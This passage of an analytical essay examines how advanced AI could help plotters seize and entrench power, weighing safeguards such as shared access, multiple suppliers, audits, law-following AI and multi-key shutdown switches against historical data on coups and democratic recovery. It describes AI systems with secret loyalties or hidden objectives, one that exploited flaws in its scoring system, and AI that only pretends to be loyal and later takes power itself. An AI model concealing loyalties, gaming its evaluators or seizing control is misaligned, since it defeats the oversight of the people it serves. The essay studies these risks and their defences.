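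The lag between closed and open models may not stay short. Companies could stop publishing their best models, or governments could forbid it. In Hammond's scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation, the gap widens around 2030, partly because of regulation and legal risk. A wider gap would make it harder for outside groups to organise but leave more power with those who controlled the closed models.

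### Unequal computing power

Two groups with the same model can get very different amounts of work from it if one can afford to run many more copies. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI system as capable as a human expert, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

Suppose a company runs two million copies of a model and a militia runs 20 copies of the same one, so the company has 100,000 times as much labour. On a job that can be divided neatly among the copies, such as searching a huge amount of software for flaws, the militia would need more than eleven years to do what the company does in an hour. This is why Forethought warns that publishing a model does not give everyone equal access if a few people own most of the computers.

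But many jobs cannot be divided this way. Even with two million copies, a plotter needs time to win a colonel's trust, and concrete needs time to set. Extra computing power would help most with hacking, research and surveillance, and least with persuading the people whose cooperation a new ruler needs.

Unequal computing power is the most convincing reason to think that power could be concentrated even if AI is widespread, because the advantage does not depend on secrecy or on acting before others catch up. It also favours companies and governments, which own the large data centres, over the small groups that might use open-weight models to weaken a state. A company that wanted to use its data centres against the state would have to keep them running while the state's police could still enter them.

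### Disorder that someone else exploits

The people who bring down a government are often not the ones who replace it. In Egypt, mass protests forced out President Hosni Mubarak in February 2011. Voters then elected Mohamed Morsi, but the army removed him in July 2013 after more mass protests. The army's commander, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, became president the next year. The army was in a better position than the protesters to form a new government.

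Outsiders can also benefit from a weakened state. In Russia, strikes and mutinies ended the Tsar's rule in early 1917, and the provisional government that followed never had firm control of the army. The Bolsheviks, who held no national office, took the capital that autumn. They had a disciplined party, armed supporters and the sympathy of many soldiers, but they still had to win a long civil war before they controlled the country.

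Widespread AI could create a similar opening. If many small groups used it for fraud, sabotage and violence, frightened citizens might accept emergency rule by anyone who promised to restore order. Forethought lists mass unemployment, new political divisions and AI-related disasters as other possible causes of turmoil, and cites research linking upheaval to coups. A crisis could also lead an army to deploy AI weapons before testing whose orders they would follow.

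In this case, widespread tools cause the disorder and whoever has exclusive tools benefits from it, so premises 2 and 4 no longer conflict. But the winner would more often be a general or president than a militia. Hammond, in his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, expects governments to be tempted to impose totalitarian control once they see AI as a threat to their authority. The original claim would then be wrong about who gains power.

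An AI company might gain power from disorder without attacking anyone. If a government could no longer protect its computer systems, it might hand that work to the company, followed by tax collection and policing. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that power could become concentrated through gradual changes as well as deliberate seizures. Officials might have good reasons to approve each contract and later find that they could not govern without the company.

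### Sharing access

Forethought recommends that several independent bodies have access to the most powerful AI, so that no small group is far ahead of everyone else. Hadshar similarly proposed to Qureshi that several branches of government should have the best systems.

The main drawback of sharing a dangerous capability is that more people could misuse or leak it. Forethought therefore suggests different rules for different capabilities. Developers would release AI that gives strategic advice to the public where possible. They would give hacking tools first to the people who protect important systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Only a few organizations would have AI that designs weapons, and several parts of government would monitor its use.

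A calculation with invented numbers suggests that a few overseers could provide most of the benefit. Suppose each overseer has a 40 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a plot and a 2 per cent chance of leaking the technology.

| Number of overseers | Chance that at least one reports a plot | Chance that at least one leaks the technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 5 | 92% | 10% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 33% |

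Going from one overseer to five makes a plot much easier to catch, but going from five to twenty adds little protection and more than triples the risk of a leak. These figures assume the overseers act independently. If a president appointed all five, they might keep quiet. A president who feared a coup by an AI company could also use that fear to justify filling the company with his own allies.

Sharing also conflicts with proposals for a single national AI project. Forethought accepts that such a project could reduce dangerous competition and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But the project would also remove the rivals who could check its work, so Forethought advises against creating one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

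### Several suppliers and independent audits

An army that bought all its AI from one company would be at risk if that company's leader had corrupted the AI. Forethought recommends using several suppliers, so that no single one could control enough weapons for a coup. This would cost more, and the different systems might work badly together. The safeguard would also fail if all the suppliers had used the same company's AI to design their products, because one secret loyalty could then spread to all those products.

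Audits could look for secret loyalties. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its inner workings or training data, failed. The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers rather than to serve a particular person, so a deliberately concealed loyalty might be harder to find.

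The experiment supports Forethought's request that companies give auditors deep access, including to training data and code. Companies have reasons to refuse, since each auditor is another person who could steal their most valuable secrets. Auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are checking. If they borrow the company's own AI, that AI could share the loyalty they are looking for and hide it from them.

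### AI that obeys the law

Forethought also wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. This is easy when the law is clear, but in a constitutional crisis a president and a parliament may each claim that the other is acting illegally. If the systems asked a committee to decide, the committee could use them to seize power itself. If they decided for themselves, someone might find a loophole. Commanders may also be unwilling to rely on weapons that could mistakenly refuse a lawful order.

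It can be dangerous for military AI to do nothing whenever the law is unclear, as Davidson's example of the 10 per cent shows. If plotters control 100 of an army's 1,000 robots and the other 900 stand still, the plotters face no opposition. If the 900 defended the constitution, they would outnumber the plotters' robots nine to one, but they would have to judge correctly which side was defending it.

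Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Within the country, the army could use them only against foreign invaders or other AI systems. Human soldiers alone would deal with a rebellion by people, and could refuse to shoot at peaceful crowds. But the army would also have to fight armed human rebels without its autonomous weapons. Forethought also warns that the rule could have dangerous results in unusual cases. For example, the rule leaves unclear what the weapons should do if plotters fought alongside their own robots.

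### Could a leader remove the safeguards?

The people all these measures restrain are often powerful enough to remove them. Forethought admits this but gives several reasons to think the measures would still help. Many people who would seize power if it were easy would not work for years to make it possible. Almost everyone else would lose from a coup, so a leader who started to remove the measures would face opposition. And a government cannot change the terms of a contract with an AI supplier without the supplier's agreement.

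The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department was an early test of this last point. The department could not make Anthropic accept its terms, so the contract restrained the department for a while. But the department then arranged to move its work to other suppliers within months. Having several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but also lets it replace a company that insists on limits. Contract terms would be a stronger safeguard if every supplier had to include the same ones, which would probably require a law.

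## Whether concentrated power can be reversed

Most dictatorships have ended, including some that began with overwhelming force. Premise 5 is that power concentrated with the help of AI would be much harder to take back. Rulers have lost power because they died, their allies turned on them, foreign armies defeated them, or crowds and strikers made the country ungovernable. Some gave up part of their power to avoid losing all of it. Premise 5 depends on how many of these outcomes AI could prevent.

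### Removal by allies

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War.

| What removed the dictator | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
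| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A dictator's most dangerous opponents have therefore been his own generals and ministers. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally, stepped down under their regime's own rules or stayed in power, so it is evidence of how dictators are forced out but gives little indication of how likely they are to fall.

Removing a dictator may also leave power as concentrated as before. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2014) studied autocracies between 1946 and 2010 and found that fewer than half of leadership changes ended the regime. When a regime did end, another autocracy replaced it about half the time. In Zimbabwe, the army forced out Robert Mugabe in November 2017, but his former deputy became president and the same party stayed in power.

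Svolik's theory explains how a dictator can escape the threat of a coup by his allies. A new dictator has to share power with the people who helped him, and they can threaten a coup if he takes more than his share. But they cannot see everything he does, and they could die if a coup fails, so they may let him take a little more power at a time. If he does this often enough, they become too weak to threaten him. Stalin had reached this position by the late 1930s.

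AI could help a dictator sooner reach the point where his allies can't remove him. Forethought warns that a coup leader could use AI systems to replace even his closest allies. A general can threaten a dictator because thousands of soldiers follow the general's orders, but he loses that power if the soldiers are replaced by AI systems that take orders directly from the dictator.

However, if the general learns that the army will receive such machines next year, he has a strong reason to act this year. Automation could therefore make a coup by allies more likely before it makes one impossible. A ruler would be safest if he automated his forces quickly or persuaded his allies that they would control the machines too.

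### Mass campaigns

Crowds have removed fewer dictators than insiders have, but they often succeed. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that about 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, including relatives and friends of police and soldiers.

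The comparison has selection problems. The dataset includes only campaigns that grew to at least 1,000 people, so it leaves out movements that the police broke up early. People may also choose peaceful methods where they expect the government not to shoot, and take up arms where it already has. Some of the difference between 53 and 26 per cent may therefore come from differences between the governments the campaigns faced.

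Nonviolent revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent did after 2010. Only 8 per cent of violent revolutions succeeded after 2010. Chenoweth suggests that governments have learned how to divide movements, and that movements have become smaller and rely too much on street marches. At its peak, the average campaign involved about 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. These figures predate the mass protests that brought down the governments of Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025.

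Marches pressure a government mainly by making its forces hesitate, as in Leipzig. Strikes also deprive it of labour. Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978 and cut production to a fraction of its normal level, which cost the Shah much of his income shortly before he fled. If machines had run the oilfields and guarded the streets, opposition from the same number of Iranians could have had far less effect.

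AI can weaken a strike without replacing every worker. If a government can keep the power stations, ports and food supply running for six months, most strikers will run out of money first. The automation of a few essential industries therefore matters more than the share of all jobs that AI can do.

### Death and foreign defeat

A dictator's death usually leaves his regime in place. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in about nine out of ten cases. But a death gives someone with different aims a chance to take over. General Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain for 36 years, chose Prince Juan Carlos to continue his system. Franco died in November 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had held free elections and adopted a democratic constitution.

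Franco depended on a successor because he could not give orders after his death. A ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might leave it instructions and put it in charge of the police. A successor who wanted reform, as Juan Carlos did, would then need the AI's cooperation to change anything.

Foreign armies have removed few dictators. Some of those dictators, like Idi Amin, had started the war themselves. His forces invaded Tanzania in 1978, and the Tanzanian army drove him out of Uganda the following year. Others were attacked first, as when the United States invaded Panama in December 1989 to remove Manuel Noriega. Automating his own country would not protect a ruler from foreign armies, because they are outside his control. But AI could protect him if it made his country much stronger than its neighbours. Forethought suggests that a coup in the country leading the world in AI could eventually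 give the plotters control over other countries too.

### Sharing power to prevent a revolt

Rulers have sometimes shared power while they still had the force to resist. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. Britain passed its first Reform Act in 1832, after riots at home and a revolution in France.

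The elites could have offered money instead, but people had little reason to believe the payments would continue after the crowds went home. The vote was a more credible promise because it let people demand payments in quiet years too.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when the vote is necessary. Suppose citizens think a revolt would be worth 40 to them, after allowing for the danger. The elite can pay them 10 in any year when a revolt is possible, and citizens value each year's payment at 90 per cent of the previous year's.

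| What the elite offers | Value to citizens | Do they accept? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now, and 10 in about half of later years | 55 | Yes |
| 10 now, and 10 in about one later year in ten | 19 | No |
| The vote, which secures 10 every year | 100 | Yes |

Citizens who can often revolt will accept payments, because they can soon threaten the elite again, but those who rarely can will insist on the vote while they have the chance.

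AI could change the value of a revolt. If automated police reduced that value from 40 to 5, the elite could end the crisis with a single payment of 5. If a revolt had no chance of succeeding, the elite would not have to offer anything.

Carvalho (2025) applies this argument to AI in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He adds that industrialists needed healthy, educated workers and could not withstand constant strikes. If AI and robots did the work, their owners would lose both reasons to compromise.

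The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue instead that much of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because it would make politicians spend money on public services, such as clean water, rather than on favours. If they are right, some members of an elite might want to share power even without a threat of revolt.

### How often countries recover

The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) collects experts' ratings of how democratic countries are. Its researchers call a substantial move away from democracy *autocratisation*. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) counted how often autocratisation was soon reversed. A recovery counted as a reversal if it was substantial, began within five years of the end of the decline, and was linked to the decline, for example because voters had thrown out the leader responsible.

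One study found 98 reversals of autocratisation in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. This means that 48 per cent of all episodes of autocratisation were reversed, and the share rose to 70 per cent in the last 30 years of that period. About 93 per cent of reversals brought a country back to its earlier level of democracy or above it. Even a complete breakdown of democracy was often temporary, as 39 of the 44 reversals that started in democracies included a period of autocracy.

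A V-Dem Institute policy brief reports that, in the last 30 years, democracy returned through such a reversal in 54 per cent of the cases where it had broken down. This figure is narrower and more relevant to premise 5.

These counts include few of the most entrenched dictatorships, because a country such as North Korea cannot become much less democratic. The five-year rule also excludes slow recoveries. Ghana does not count, because Jerry Rawlings ruled for more than a decade after his 1981 coup before the country began to democratise in 1992. The 48 per cent therefore measures how often countries recover quickly, and some of the others recovered later.

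Many recoveries also do not last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines 68 reversals that restored roughly the earlier level of democracy. In 36 of them, the country was undemocratic both before and after. Among the countries that did return to democracy, about 82 per cent of those that recovered before 1994 stayed at that level for at least five years, compared with only about 10 per cent of those that recovered later. The two later recoveries that lasted five years were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries became undemocratic again in the sixth year.

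Somer and McCoy (2026) give a less encouraging count. Of 25 countries where elected governments had eroded democracy since 1990, only four had regained their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka had kept it for more than five years.

These results differ partly because researchers classify the same countries differently. Somer and McCoy treat Sri Lanka as the one lasting recovery. Bianchi and colleagues cite it as a failed one, because the president elected in 2015 to restore democracy tried to bring back his authoritarian predecessor in 2018. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) lists it as a democracy that has been improving since 2020, not as a reversal. Somer and McCoy count Poland among the four recoveries, but V-Dem still rated it lower for 2025 than for 2015.

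According to the latest V-Dem figures, 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 more democratic, and ten of the 18 were recovering from an earlier decline. Three of those were new to the list: Botswana, Guatemala and Mauritius. Zambia was still on it, although its government had begun to restrict rights again. V-Dem no longer counted the declines in Russia and Türkiye as active because both had become stable autocracies.

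On this evidence, concentrated power can often be reversed, but the reversal is easily undone. All of the evidence comes from countries where rulers still depended on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers. It also mostly concerns power concentrated by insiders, so it is a loose guide to what would happen after a company or militia took over.

### A state that needs fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states have served their citizens partly because they depended on them. Governments wanted taxes, so they had a reason to educate people and help businesses grow. They also wanted willing soldiers, and extended political rights partly to get them. The paper suggests that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep governments useful to their people.

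Soldiers and police could refuse a government's orders or, if it had harmed their families, stand aside while others overthrew it. That reason for standing aside would not apply to an automated force, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

This could happen without anyone seizing power. Ministries might replace staff with AI to save money, and armies might do so because their rivals had. The paper also predicts that AI will make law so complicated that people can't understand their rights without asking an AI system. Elections could continue even if voters had little influence on what the state did.

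The paper's main precedent is the *rentier state*, which relies on income such as oil revenue and so needs less tax from its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore everyone else. But the link between natural resources and dictatorship is disputed. Botswana depends heavily on diamonds, yet in 2024 a party that had governed for nearly six decades lost an election and left office peacefully.

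Oil states also needed human help, as the strike in Iran showed, and AI states might need less of it. An AI state might therefore become more independent of its people than rentier states have been. Rentier states also show that institutions can survive long after a government's financial reason to keep them has weakened.

Carvalho takes the argument further by imagining a family that owns a car factory. Today the family has to sell cars to buy food and clothes and to pay its cooks and gardeners, and it pays tax in the process. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that grow its food and run its house. It would no longer need customers or workers, and it would make few sales for the state to tax. The family would depend on hardly anyone, whereas even a feudal lord needed his peasants and stewards.

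This is an extreme case, and a robot-run estate would still need metals, spare parts and protection. Carvalho presents this case as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario. He argues that it could occur even if AI were cheap and many companies sold it, because cheap AI would also replace workers.

### Could an arrangement of power last indefinitely?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution in place for millions of years or more. Institutions have changed because people die, forget, disagree and misunderstand their predecessors. AI systems could avoid these problems.

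The first part of their argument is that computers can store information without losing any of it. A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what its drafters meant. An AI system that understood the founders' aims in detail could answer new questions as they would have, and engineers could keep exact copies of it.

The second part is that many AI systems could enforce those aims and check each other for changes. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of becoming corrupted, and every year the copies take a majority vote to correct any that have changed. A single copy would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century unchanged. With five copies, at least three would have to fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 per year. With eleven copies, the chance of a majority failing is about 1 in 2 billion per year.

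These numbers hold only if the copies fail independently. If all eleven had the same hidden flaw, they could all make the same mistake, and the vote would not correct it. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that people will have learned to build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims they are given, which nobody can do today.

The third part concerns enemies. The paper's claim about millions of years applies to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers had set up and equipped to defend itself. A small group that had taken over one country would not meet this condition, and it could lose a war even if it preserved its aims perfectly. Lock-in therefore requires either control of most of the world or rivals who are unable or unwilling to interfere.

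A ruler would also have to want a permanent system. Some dictators care mainly about their own comfort and have no detailed plan for the far future. But one who feared for his family after his death might accept a permanent system for that reason alone.

### What a ruler would still depend on

For at least some years, rulers would need other people to keep their AI running. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, and those factories need machines that only one Dutch company makes. A small group that seized a country could keep using the chips already there, but it would struggle to replace them if foreign suppliers refused to sell. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, about 59 per cent would still work after five years, so an embargo would weaken the group slowly.

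Technicians would have influence sooner, because data centres need people to repair cooling systems and replace parts. A few hundred specialists can be harder to do without than a million clerks, but so small a group is also easy to watch, pay well and threaten. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1. If robots became that cheap and were skilled enough for this work, the technicians would lose their influence too.

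Rivals abroad could help the new rulers' opponents by sheltering exiles, supplying weapons and sharing AI tools. They would be most likely to help if they felt threatened themselves. They could also decide to trade with the new rulers, as foreign governments often have after coups.

The ruler might also lose control of the AI. Forethought considers the possibility that plotters use AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. After the coup initially succeeds, these systems might take power from its leaders. That would end the group's rule without returning power to the public. Hackers could also turn the systems against the ruler, just as plotters might have captured them from the state.

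Finally, opponents could use AI too. Carvalho notes that cheap, widely available AI would stop leading companies from coercing people by cutting off their access. If citizens could run capable models at home, they could organise and plan in ways that the ruler's AI might miss. This reply has the same weakness as premise 2, because a ruler with far more computing power could use AI to find these citizens.

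These dependencies matter even if each is weak, because reducing a risk is very different from removing it. Suppose a dictator has an 8 per cent chance of losing power each year, divided among the causes in Svolik's count.

| What AI changes | Yearly chance of losing power | Years until the chance of having lost power reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8 |
| Halves the risk of a coup | 5.3% | 13 |
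| Removes the risk of a coup | 2.6% | 26 |
| Also removes uprisings and public pressure | 1% | About 70 |

The yearly 8 per cent is invented, and closing one route might make opponents try another. But the table suggests that AI would prolong a dictatorship by years if it merely reduced the need for soldiers and officials, and that the dictatorship would last for generations only if AI almost eliminated that need.

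### Reversal before and after automation

A seizure of power is easiest to undo in its first hours or days, while most people are still deciding whether to accept it. In March 1920, a rebellious German naval brigade occupied Berlin and declared a right-wing politician, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. Most of the army stood aside. But millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and central bank officials refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

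South Korea reversed a seizure of power even faster. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Members climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration they voted unanimously to end martial law. Many of the soldiers avoided using force. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

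Kapp needed clerks and bankers, and Yoon needed soldiers who would drag politicians out of the South Korean parliament. Both men might have held on longer if automated systems had paid Kapp's troops and guarded the parliament's doors, but those systems would have had to be in place beforehand. A small group from outside the state would be in a weaker position because it would usually have to capture or build them first.

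AI could help a group take power before it could help the group keep it. Hackers might disable an army in an afternoon but still need thousands of people to run the country. While the group depended on those people, the old ways of reversing a takeover would still be available. They would gradually disappear as the group automated the police, the tax system and essential industries.

Even without AI, delay makes recovery harder. In Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, the political scientist Carolina Plescia stresses acting early because institutions are much harder to restore once damaged. In Poland, the party that lost power in 2023 had already filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its supporters, and the tribunal then obstructed the new government's reforms.

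The people who remove a ruler may not want to undo everything he did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that new leaders inherit the unusually strong powers their predecessors created. Bianchi and colleagues found that governments elected to restore democracy often keep those powers because the powers help them stay in office. After an AI-backed dictatorship, new leaders might inherit an obedient automated army. A new president could promise to dismantle it but would have good reasons to keep it until after the next election.

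### The dilemma of reversibility

A country could try to design its systems in advance so that concentrated power can be reversed. For example, a group of independent officials could hold keys that together shut down the army's AI weapons. But plotters could also use those keys to disarm a legitimate government.

Suppose nine officials each hold a key. Each official has a 70 per cent chance of being free and willing to use it after a real seizure of power, and plotters have a 10 per cent chance of winning over each official before a coup.

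| Keys needed | Chance of stopping a usurper | Chance that plotters can shut down the army |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | 61% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 46% | Less than 0.001% |

Requiring five keys seems to solve most of the problem only if the officials decide independently, as the calculation assumes. A president might appoint all nine, or a usurper might arrest five of them on the first night. Plotters could also try to steal the keys electronically, and one flaw in the system might give them every key at once.

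Other safeguards have the same problem. Private communication lets citizens organise against a dictator, but it also lets plotters hide their plans against an elected government. Soldiers who question orders may refuse to fire on a crowd, but they may also refuse to defend parliament from armed men. Widely available AI helps people resist a ruler who has seized power, but it also gives the next plotters better tools.

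Methods of reversing concentrated power that need very large numbers of people, such as general strikes and fair elections, are safer because a small group cannot easily use them. However, they take days or months to work, while a coup can succeed in hours. They also lose their force if the state no longer needs workers or can ignore voters. Faster methods need fewer people, which makes them more useful to plotters. For example, if a few officials had an emergency switch that could stop a coup in time, it would be one of the first things the next plotters tried to capture.
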